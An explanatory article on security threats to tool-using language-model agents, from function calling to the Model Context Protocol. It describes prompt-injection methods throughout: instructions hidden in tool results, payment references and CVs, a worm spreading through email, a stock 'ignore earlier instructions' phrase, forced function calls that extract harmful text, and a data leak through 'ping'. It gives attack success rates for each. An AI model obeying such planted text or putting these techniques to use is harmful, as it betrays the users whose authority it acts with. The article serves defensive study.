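# Security threats when language-model agents use tools: from function calling to shared tool protocols

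## What happens when a language model calls a tool?

A language-model agent is software that works through a task by repeatedly using a large language model to choose the next step. The model only reads and produces text, so the agent needs tools to check an account balance, send an email or edit a file. Tools are ordinary programs that other software runs at the model's request. Most agents reach their tools through function calling, a feature that lets the model output a structured request to run a named function, which the application then executes.

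In 2023, developers usually built tools directly into their applications. Since late 2024, applications have increasingly used tools from separate servers, often controlled by third parties, through a shared protocol. The main such protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In both designs, someone who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence what the tools do. Both designs also run the same loop between model and application, so the security analysis of either starts with that loop.

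### The tool-use loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides the loop into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the tool definitions. A tool definition is the name, natural-language description and input schema that tell the model what a tool does and how to call it.
2. The model answers in prose, or it outputs one or more structured calls.
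3. The application reads each call and runs the matching code.
4. The application sends a second request, which contains everything from before plus the call and the tool result, meaning whatever the tool returned.
5. The model continues from there, with a final answer or with another call.

In OpenAI's format, the definition of a tool that sends money could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
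  "name": "transfer_funds",
  "description": "Sends money from the customer's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "recipient": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "recipient"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

And this is a call that the model could output after reading it:

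```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "transfer_funds",
  "arguments": "{\"amount\": 8000, \"recipient\": \"987654\"}"
}
```

At this point the call is only text, and no money moves until other software acts on it. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The application can therefore check the amount, the recipient or the user's permissions before it executes the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, bases its whole argument on this separation between requesting an action and executing it. It treats the model as an untrusted component that requests actions, and it does not count a forbidden request as a security violation if the surrounding system blocks the action before it runs.

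The schema does a little of this checking. With "strict" on, OpenAI makes the model's calls conform to the schema, so the model cannot add an extra field. But a schema like the one above constrains only the format of a call, so a request to send $50,000 to a thief's account is still valid.

Some tools run on the model provider's servers instead of in the application. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and code execution this way, and it usually feeds the output back to the model before the application receives anything. The model still does not run the tools itself, but the application's developer loses the chance to inspect a web page before the model reads it.

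The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The application rebuilds it on every pass, so the result of the first tool call is still there when the model writes the fifth call. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, next to the developer's instructions. Anthropic has the application return tool results in a message with the user role.

### Seven places to tamper

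Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, compress the loop into a formula, which they use as the basis for an experiment comparing function calling with MCP:

R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O), where O = Fn(Fp)

S is the system prompt, U the user prompt and T the set of available tools. The reasoning step r uses these to select a function Fn and its parameters Fp. Running the function on the parameters gives the output O, and the synthesis step ρ turns everything into the response R.

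In one example, the system prompt (S) gives a banking agent a transfer limit of $10,000. The customer's prompt (U) is a request to send $8,000 to account 987654. The available tools (T) are a balance check, a transfer function and a two-factor verification function. The model picks the transfer function (Fn) and fills in the amount and account number as its parameters (Fp). The function's output (O) shows that the transfer succeeded and that $42,000 remains. In its response (R), the model tells the customer that the transfer went through.

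Each of the seven elements is an attack surface. The table pairs the kinds of tampering that Gasmi and colleagues describe with the people who could carry them out.

| Element | Who could tamper with it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| S, system prompt | An insider with access to the configuration; anyone who can plant text in the conversation history | Add a false directive that waives verification for some transfers |
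| U, user prompt | A dishonest customer; the author of text that an honest customer pastes in | Slip an instruction into an ordinary request |
| T, tool set | Whoever writes, stores or delivers the tool definitions | Add a transfer tool that needs no authentication |
| Fn, chosen function | Someone who intercepts traffic between model and application; someone whose text steers the model | Swap the verification function for the transfer function |
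| Fp, parameters | Someone who intercepts the call; someone whose text steers the model | Raise the amount or change the recipient |
| O, output | The tool's operator; someone who intercepts its reply; the author of outside text that the tool returns | Turn "failed" into "verified" |
| R, response | Someone between the application and the customer's screen; someone whose text steers the model | Report a failed transfer as completed |

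The model reads S, U, T and O, and it writes Fn, Fp and R. An attacker can alter what the model writes by breaking into the software or the network, but it is usually much easier to put text where the model will read it and get the model to write the harmful call itself.

The example also doesn't specify what enforces the $10,000 limit. As described, the limit is only a sentence in S, which cannot block a transfer. One attack that Gasmi and colleagues sketch adds a field to Fp that switches the limit off, but this works only if the bank's transfer function acts on such a field. If the function itself refuses anything above $10,000, neither changing S nor raising the amount in Fp gets around the limit, though a transfer of $8,000 to the wrong account would still go through.

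The formula describes a single pass, but real tasks take several. In a longer version of the bank example, S requires identity verification for transfers above $5,000, so the same $8,000 request needs three calls. The first sends the customer a code, the second checks the code and returns an authorisation token, and the third uses the token to make the transfer. The model uses each output to choose the next Fn and Fp, so a forged O can trigger a transfer, whereas in a single pass it can only distort the answer to the customer.

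### The security vocabulary

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties whom the system's owner trusts to different degrees. The bank's agent has one where the customer's message comes in, one where the model's call reaches code that can move money, and one where a tool returns outside text. MITRE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault as mixing trusted and untrusted data in the same data structure or structured message. A model's context fits that definition even in normal operation.

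Prompt injection exploits the mixture. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent, for example as a bank customer who claims that the limit no longer applies. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or a tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Similarly, if the bank's agent can list past transactions, anyone who pays the customer one cent can write instructions in the payment reference, and the agent will place them in the model's context. If the model follows them, the customer can lose money without having done anything wrong.

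The stranger can profit from this because the agent acts with the customer's authority. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells the nearly true story of a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user gave the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, but no way to specify which one applied to a given write.

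Least privilege limits the damage an attack can do by giving each component, user or process only the permissions its task requires. The idea goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure to apply it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but it let the network command "ping" run without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that "ping" performs. An agent fixing code rarely needs to run "ping" with unrestricted arguments.

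Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a study's own definition of success. Gasmi and colleagues also report a refusal rate, the share of attempts that the agent declines, since an attack can fail for other reasons, such as a malformed call. The success rate depends heavily on which attack the researchers chose, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent would resist the other attacks a determined attacker will try. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarise a web page with a hidden command to upload a secret file. The plain command worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where it worked in 26%. When they surrounded the same command with text that imitated a source the model trusts more, the rates rose to 56–70% on all the models.

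### Why the model does not reliably separate instructions from data

A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F runs on the developer's prompt p followed by the data d. Joining them this way does not stop d from containing instructions.

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless application pastes them into its query. Parameterised queries solved this by having the application send the query and the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar that determines where a value can appear. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out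 that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C says more bluntly that a model only ever predicts the next token.

Developers wrap system, user and tool text in tags, and they train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Ye and colleagues have evidence for why. They put identical web text under different tags and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, so that it could learn only what the tags change. Then they wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifier scored the messages as 76–88% user and never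 more than 20% tool. It should have found almost no user text if the tags governed how a model represents text.

The scores also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, all using the same command wrapped in different text, the success rate rose from 2% when the command scored least like user text to 70% when it scored most like it. Ye and colleagues leave larger models, which may behave differently, to future work. Still, the result agrees with earlier evidence. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two, and that neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning produced one that was both reliable and useful.

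Whether a model can be built to separate instructions from data is less settled than some of the literature suggests. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for models that represent instructions and data in one shared space and lack an enforced separation. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing that representation by rotating the vectors that represent data, so that the same word reaches the model in a different form depending on its role. Models with this change separate the two better, even without dedicated safety training, but the separation is not guaranteed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and the evidence does not seem to support a much stronger claim.

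The difference between "impossible" and "nobody has managed it" hardly matters to someone designing an agent now. David C advises rating the harm of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the bank, that means treating whoever sent the one-cent payment as if they could call the transfer function themselves. They could take up to $10,000 per transfer if the function enforces the limit, or the whole balance at once if the limit exists only in the system prompt.

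## What could already go wrong with function calling?

In the simplest function-calling design, the application's developer writes every tool and runs it inside the application. Some threats exist even in this design, so they aren't caused by a shared protocol such as MCP. Outside text in tool results can steer the model, and software can act on the model's arguments without checking them. Users can also extract forbidden content from the model through those arguments, and an agent can have access to tools its task doesn't need.

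### Instructions in tool results

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and showed what it could do to an agent with tools. The researchers built a chat application on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, that could search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. The tools returned prepared content, so the attacks affected no real accounts.

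An attacker only had to put text where one of the agent's tools would retrieve it. In one demonstration, an email made the agent read the address book and forward the attacker's text to the contacts, whose assistants could then do the same. In another, the agent saved the attacker's instructions in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then the attack resumed.

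Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text in a web page that the user had open. The text instructed the model to find out the user's name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. Bing Chat asked the user, who was posing as a journalist, friendly questions about work, then offered a link to an "exclusive" community. The link's address contained the user's name in scrambled form. Bing Chat normally ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training), but similar text worked when it came from a page. Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

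### How often injections worked in 2024

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted in tool results. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 user requests, all of which need a tool that returns outside text, with each of 62 attacker instructions. In one case, a user asks for a dentist's reviews, and one review contains a request to book an appointment. The attacker controls one field of one tool result and can't try again with different wording. The test starts when that result arrives. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the harmful call next or, where the goal is theft, if it fetches the private data and then emails it out.

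These attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-4 with a ReAct prompt, which has the model write its reasoning and chosen action as ordinary text for the application to parse. Adding a stock phrase that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions raised the rate to 47%. For a GPT-4 model fine-tuned for function calling, the rates were 6.6% without the phrase and 7.1% with it. Function calling was therefore safer in this test, but the function-calling model sent the private data to the attacker every time it retrieved it.

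*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real use because its agents had to choose their own tools and finish the user's task over several calls. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. Pairing tasks with goals within each setting gives 629 cases. A program checks the simulated accounts to see whether money moved or an email was sent. The benchmark doesn't use a second model as judge because the injection might fool that model too.

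The main attack was a message, written to look like a note from the user, that told the model to do another task first. The attacker knew the user's name and which model was running, but wrote the text in advance. The attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, 33.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weakest models looked safest partly because they couldn't complete the attacker's task. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved only about a third of the user's tasks even without an attack.

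Success rates varied widely around these averages. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, but never for one travel goal that combined an expensive hotel booking with a data leak. Wording also mattered: a bare "to do" note worked in 3.7% of cases and the fake message from the user in 57.7%. The same fake-message attack on the same model succeeded 47.7% of the time in the comparison of models, so the decimals deserve little trust.

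### What newer models resist

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), includes a benchmark of indirect attacks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed that benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate browser test from the same card.

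TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives figures that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August. VentureBeat broke down the card for Claude Opus 4.8 and, in an earlier article, the card for Opus 4.6.

| Model | What the attacker could do | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Make up to 15 attempts, in a benchmark with 1,130 widely applicable attacks | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
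| GPT-5.6 Sol | Make up to 15 attempts on the same benchmark | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attack a browser agent in 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hide instructions in content that an agent processes | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Use an automated tool that adapts its attacks to a coding agent | 7.03% on one attempt, 2.09% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
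| Claude Opus 4.6 | Make up to 200 attempts on an agent that controls a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt; within 200, 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |

An attack success rate depends on the model, the attacker and the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 3.77% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in the one Anthropic helped build, and both figures are correct. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but most attacks on the graphical interface eventually succeeded.

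The number of attempts matters because planting text takes little effort. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, an attacker would succeed within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for one attempt in an earlier Gray Swan test. At that rate, the formula gives 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some targets can be compromised quickly while others resist nearly every attack. The formula therefore overstates the danger to the average target, but the single-attempt rate alone badly understates it.

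No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In September 2026, it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

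Tests from outside the large developers are harder to compare with these. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists rates for May 2026 from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these mean little without a description of the attacker. Researchers also still use AgentDojo, which had grown to over 900 combinations by June 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four settings, on two attack surfaces, and reports that their behavior varied substantially. The developers' best results therefore shouldn't be treated as typical of current models.

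### Arguments that nobody checks

An injection does more damage if the tool's code uses whatever the model writes without checking it. Suppose the bank's agent has a tool that looks up payments by pasting the payee's name into a database query. Anyone who can steer the model can then attempt an ordinary SQL injection by getting it to write a database command in place of the name. The tool's schema doesn't stop this, because a database command is a valid string. A tool that pastes a file name into a shell command has the same flaw, and an attacker who exploits it may gain control of the machine.

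Programmers know how to fix both. Parameterised queries protect the database, and the tool can run a fixed program with the file name passed as plain data instead of sending a command line to a shell. Using a model changes only who might have supplied the input. A developer who would never trust input from a web form may trust an argument because it came from the application's own model.

Web requests are harder to check because a valid address can contain a secret. Fetching a page sends the address to the server that hosts it, so if a model adds the user's name to the address, the server receives the name. Greshake and colleagues note that an attacker could use searches and page requests this way, although both look like reading. The "ping" leak in Claude Code worked on the same principle. A "read-only" tool can therefore still leak data, and the developer has to consider where each request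 goes as well as whether it is well formed.

### Forbidden content in the arguments

A function call's arguments can also do harm without any tool running. In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) defined a function whose description asked for harmful text as the value of a required parameter. They then used a setting that forced the model to call it. The model wrote the harmful text as the parameter's value, and the attacker read it in the call.

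The attacker here is someone who can define functions and choose the settings, typically a customer of the model's developer. Wu and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on six models of the time, with up to five variations of each, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Success rates ran from 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 100% for three of the models. They repeated the test on three models with the same text in an ordinary chat message, and again with the function in place but the model free to decline the call:

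| Model | Forced call | Ordinary chat | Optional call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 4% | 32% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak worked because developers had given function arguments less safety training than chat answers, and because forcing the call removed the model's chance to refuse. The results for all three models fit the explanation about forced calls. The explanation about training fits Claude and Gemini, which let through far more harmful requests in an optional call than in chat, but not GPT-4o, which let through fewer. Google's safety filter apparently didn't cover function arguments, since it blocked about a third of the requests in two other jailbreaks but none in this one.

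A short warning at the end of the function's description cut the attack's success rate to 10% on an older GPT-4 model and to zero on the three models in the table. Wu and colleagues tested the warning only against their own function, and an attacker who writes the description can leave it out. The results are over two years old and don't show how today's models behave. Developers still need to apply content checks to function arguments as well as to the replies that users see.

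### More power than the task needs

An agent that only answers questions about a bank balance doesn't need a transfer function, but if it has one, an attacker can use it through a successful injection. To measure how much this matters, Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the tools that the user's request called for before it read any outside text, and they withheld the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails might then be able to read emails but not send them.

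Restricting the agent's tools in AgentDojo reduced the attack success rate from roughly half of cases to 7.5%. The attacks failed because the agent lacked a tool they needed, not because the model had become better at recognising them. Many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goal requires sending or changing something.

Limiting an agent to the tools its task requires does not always prevent an attack, because in 17% of the cases those tools were enough to carry it out. For example, an agent paying a bill must be able to send money, and the bill may contain the injection. Choosing tools in advance also fails when the result of one step determines what the agent must do next. In a long conversation, hidden text could tell the model to wait until a later request makes the tool needed for the attack available again.

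### Third-party tools before MCP

In March 2023, OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, which outside developers wrote and ran on their own servers. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) worked out how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store to see which of those attacks were realistic. They read each plugin's description and interface specification and tried out the suspicious ones in ChatGPT.

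Iqbal and colleagues counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data and 27 that could hijack a user's account on another service. They were counting risky capabilities rather than attacks, and they stress that careless design could explain these as well as malice. Two plugins managed remote computers. One asked users for their password or private key, and the other asked them to add its own key to their server's list of authorised logins. Either plugin's operator could have taken over the machine, and so could anyone who broke into the operator's systems. Another plugin turned conversations into PDF files, and in the test it received the credentials in the conversation.

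A plugin could also affect a conversation without the user calling it, because ChatGPT loaded the description of every enabled plugin into the context. The description of one plugin for writing Amazon product listings included an instruction to reply in English, and ChatGPT did so even for a user who wrote in another language and hadn't used the plugin. That instruction was harmless, but a hostile one could have reached the model the same way.

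OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed. But the code ran on the plugin developers' servers, where it could change without OpenAI seeing it. Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms host the code themselves. When they reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and the mechanisms they described don't depend on anything specific to ChatGPT.

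### What the developer controlled

A developer who writes every tool has control that was lost with the plugin system. The developer writes the tool definitions, so an outsider can insert instructions there only by breaking into the development process. The developer also writes the code that receives each call and can enforce limits in it, such as the bank's. Credentials can stay inside the application, where each function uses the ones it needs and no third party sees them. A tool changes only when the developer releases a new version, so the developer can test it first.

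Developers can waste this control by pasting arguments into a shell command or by giving a balance-checking agent the power to transfer money. They can also give up part of it without adopting a shared protocol, for example by writing a tool that calls an outside weather service. The developer still controls the tool's definition and calling code, but the service's operator can change the replies at any time. An email tool has the same weakness even if the developer wrote all its code, because anyone who knows the user's address can send text that the tool will return.

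## How did function calling grow into a shared protocol, and how does that protocol work?

In 2023, OpenAI introduced two ways for its models to use tools. ChatGPT plugins came first, on 23 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). To make a plugin, an outside developer built a web API, described it in a standard machine-readable format called OpenAPI, and wrote a short manifest file. OpenAI's announcement includes a sample manifest for a to-do list plugin, with one description for people and another for the model. Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation.

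Function calling followed on 13 June for developers building their own applications. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes two models fine-tuned to recognise when a request needs a function and to write the arguments as JSON. In the announcement, OpenAI already warned of what researchers now call indirect prompt injection, and advised developers to rely only on trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before the application sent an email or bought something.

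Plugins didn't catch on, and OpenAI later dropped them. In June 2023, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a blog post, since withdrawn, reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins had not yet found a market. When OpenAI announced plugins, it predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI, and the standard that emerged came from a competitor.

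### The connector problem

Function calling gave developers a format for requesting a tool, but they still had to write the connection to each tool. Even if one company's assistant could already read a ticketing system, another company's assistant needed its own definitions, calling code and login handling for it. With N applications and M tools, developers have to write up to N × M connectors. If every application and tool supports one shared protocol, they need only N + M implementations. Five applications and 20 tools would then need 25 implementations instead of up to 100 connectors. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese article on MCP's spread, calls N + M an idealised figure, and applications still differ in which parts of the protocol they support.

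David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, told Stack Overflow (2026) that MCP grew out of his frustration at having to copy things in and out of the prompt. He had also been working on an internal project related to the Language Server Protocol, he told Latent Space. Microsoft created that protocol for a similar problem in programming tools, where each code editor needed its own support for each programming language. The protocol lets a language's developers write one "language server" that works with any compatible editor.

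MCP applies the same arrangement to AI applications and their tools. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the revision of 25 November 2025, acknowledges the Language Server Protocol as an influence. The analogy is weaker for security because an editor mostly shows a language server's output to a programmer, whereas an AI application passes an MCP server's text to a model that may follow it as an instruction.

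### From Anthropic's project to a common standard

According to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), Soria Parra proposed the protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic published it as open source on 25 November. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes the first working version, in which Anthropic's desktop application started servers as processes on the user's computer and exchanged messages with them locally.

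Anthropic's main competitors adopted the protocol within five months. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* cites TechCrunch reports from 25 March 2025 on OpenAI's decision and from 9 April on Google's. On 9 December 2025, the Model Context Protocol Blog announced that MCP was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic therefore no longer owns the protocol, although Soria Parra is still one of its lead maintainers. According to @IT, the Agentic AI Foundation's members included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

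Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that monthly downloads of the software libraries developers use to build MCP clients and servers rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Downloads exaggerate use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but growth on that scale is hard to explain without much wider adoption.

In March 2026, the technology chief of the AI search company Perplexity announced that the company was abandoning MCP internally in favour of ordinary web APIs. The same month, the infrastructure company Cloudflare published a critique of MCP's architecture for large-scale agents. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French article, reports both events. Cloudflare nevertheless supported the protocol's next revision from the day of its release in July.

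### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or elsewhere. The host creates one client for each server to handle the connection. For example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the error-tracking service Sentry and another when it connects to a local file server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

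The host keeps the full conversation and decides what each server receives. One of the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. For example, a weather server might receive only the name of a city. This limits what the host sends, but the text a server returns can still influence the model's later calls to other servers.

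MCP covers only the link between client and server. It doesn't specify how the host uses its model, so the host still presents tools to the model through function calling, with the same loop of request, call and result. MCP gives the host a standard way to fetch tool definitions before the loop starts and to forward calls while it runs.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples now runs an MCP server. A customer connects it to another company's desktop assistant and asks the assistant to send $8,000 to account 987654. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, the request goes through five steps.

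**1. Connection.** The customer adds the server's address to the assistant and logs in to the bank. The host creates a client for this server. The client can send an optional `server/discover` request to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports. Every server must answer this request.

**2. Tool discovery.** The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. One of them could look like this:

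```json
{
  "name": "transfer_funds",
  "title": "Transfer money",
  "description": "Sends money from the customer's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "recipient": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "recipient"]
  }
}
```

A developer would write nearly the same definition for function calling. The schema has a different field name, and the title is for the host to show the user. But the bank wrote this definition, and the assistant's developer may never have seen it.

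**3. Insertion into the context.** The host combines the bank's tools with those from every other connected server into a single set. It converts the definitions to the format its model provider expects and sends them to the model with the customer's request.

**4. The call.** The model outputs an ordinary function call. The host intercepts it, works out which server offers the tool, and can ask the customer for approval. The client then sends the call to the bank. This version follows the example in the maintainers' announcement, with the login token left out:

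```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: transfer_funds
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "transfer_funds",
    "arguments": { "amount": 8000, "recipient": "987654" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0" },
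      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The body uses JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling a function on another machine. The `_meta` field contains the protocol version, the client's identity and the features the client supports.

**5. The result.** The bank's server runs its code and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
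    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Transfer complete. Balance: $42,000." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The host adds this content to the context as a tool result, and the model writes its answer to the customer. The model and the server never communicate directly, so the host can inspect everything that passes between them. In Gasmi and colleagues' formula, the bank now supplies part of the tool set, T, as well as the output, O.

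A server can also change its tools while the assistant is running. If the client has subscribed to these changes, the server sends it a notification, and the client normally fetches the new list. The server doesn't guarantee delivery, so the project's overview recommends that clients also check for changes themselves. The host can then give the model a tool definition that didn't exist when the customer connected the server.

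### What else servers and clients can exchange

Besides tools, a server can offer resources and prompts. A resource is data for the model or the user to read, such as a file or the structure of a database. A prompt is a reusable template for the user. For example, the bank could offer its customers a prompt for a standard monthly spending review. By contrast, the specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model decides when to call them.

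Servers can also send requests to the client, either for information or confirmation from the user (elicitation) or for a completion from the client's model (sampling). The bank's server could use sampling to sort a customer's payments into categories without the bank running or paying for its own model. The revision of 25 November 2025 requires the user's explicit approval for every sampling request, but according to the same document, MCP cannot enforce its consent rules at the protocol level, so enforcement depends on the host.

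Roots are the locations, usually folders, that a client specifies for a server to work within. A code editor might use them to point a file server to the current project. But a local server with wider disk access can still access files outside the roots unless something else restricts it.

Messages travel over one of two transports. With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a local process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. This server usually has one client and runs on the user's machine, often with the user's permissions. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request, and the server can stream its reply. A remote server typically serves many clients and needs a way to identify them, so MCP recommends the authorization standard OAuth for obtaining access tokens. The maintainers plan to bring the two transports closer together,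 and *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) proposes that local servers use Streamable HTTP messages over stdio.

### What changed in July 2026

Each revision of MCP has a date as its name. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists five: 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28. The latest changed how messages work more than any earlier revision did, because it removed the protocol's sessions.

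Under the 2025-11-25 version of the protocol, the client and server began with a handshake to exchange versions and features. A server on Streamable HTTP could then issue a session ID, which the client included in every later request. The server used this ID to look up the information it had stored about the client.

That worked well on one machine, but a large service spreads its requests over many, and a client's second request might reach a machine that has no record of the first. Operators had to either send each client back to the same machine every time or maintain a shared store of sessions. Soria Parra told the MLOps Community that the designers had kept sessions because they saw agents as somewhat stateful. The difficulties became clear when very large cloud companies tried to run MCP on thousands of servers.

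The revision of 28 July 2026 removes the handshake and the session ID. Each request now carries its own metadata, as in the bank example, so any machine can answer it. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) describes this as a move from a "bidirectional stateful protocol" to a stateless one based on requests and responses.

Some tasks still need a memory of earlier steps, so the server creates a handle, an identifier for its stored data, and returns it in a tool result. The model passes the handle back as an argument in its next call. The bank's authorisation token in the three-call transfer works similarly. The maintainers prefer this to a hidden session because the model can see the handle and use it across tools. Because the handle sits in the context with everything else the model reads, a server should not treat possession of it as proof of who is calling.

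Requests from the server to the client changed too. Suppose that the bank wants the customer to confirm the $8,000 transfer. Under 2025-11-25, its server sent an elicitation request to the client in the middle of the call, over a connection that both sides had to keep open. Under 2026-07-28, it uses what the specification calls a multi-round-trip request:

1. The client sends the transfer call.
2. The server replies with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question for the customer.
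3. The host shows the question and collects the answer.
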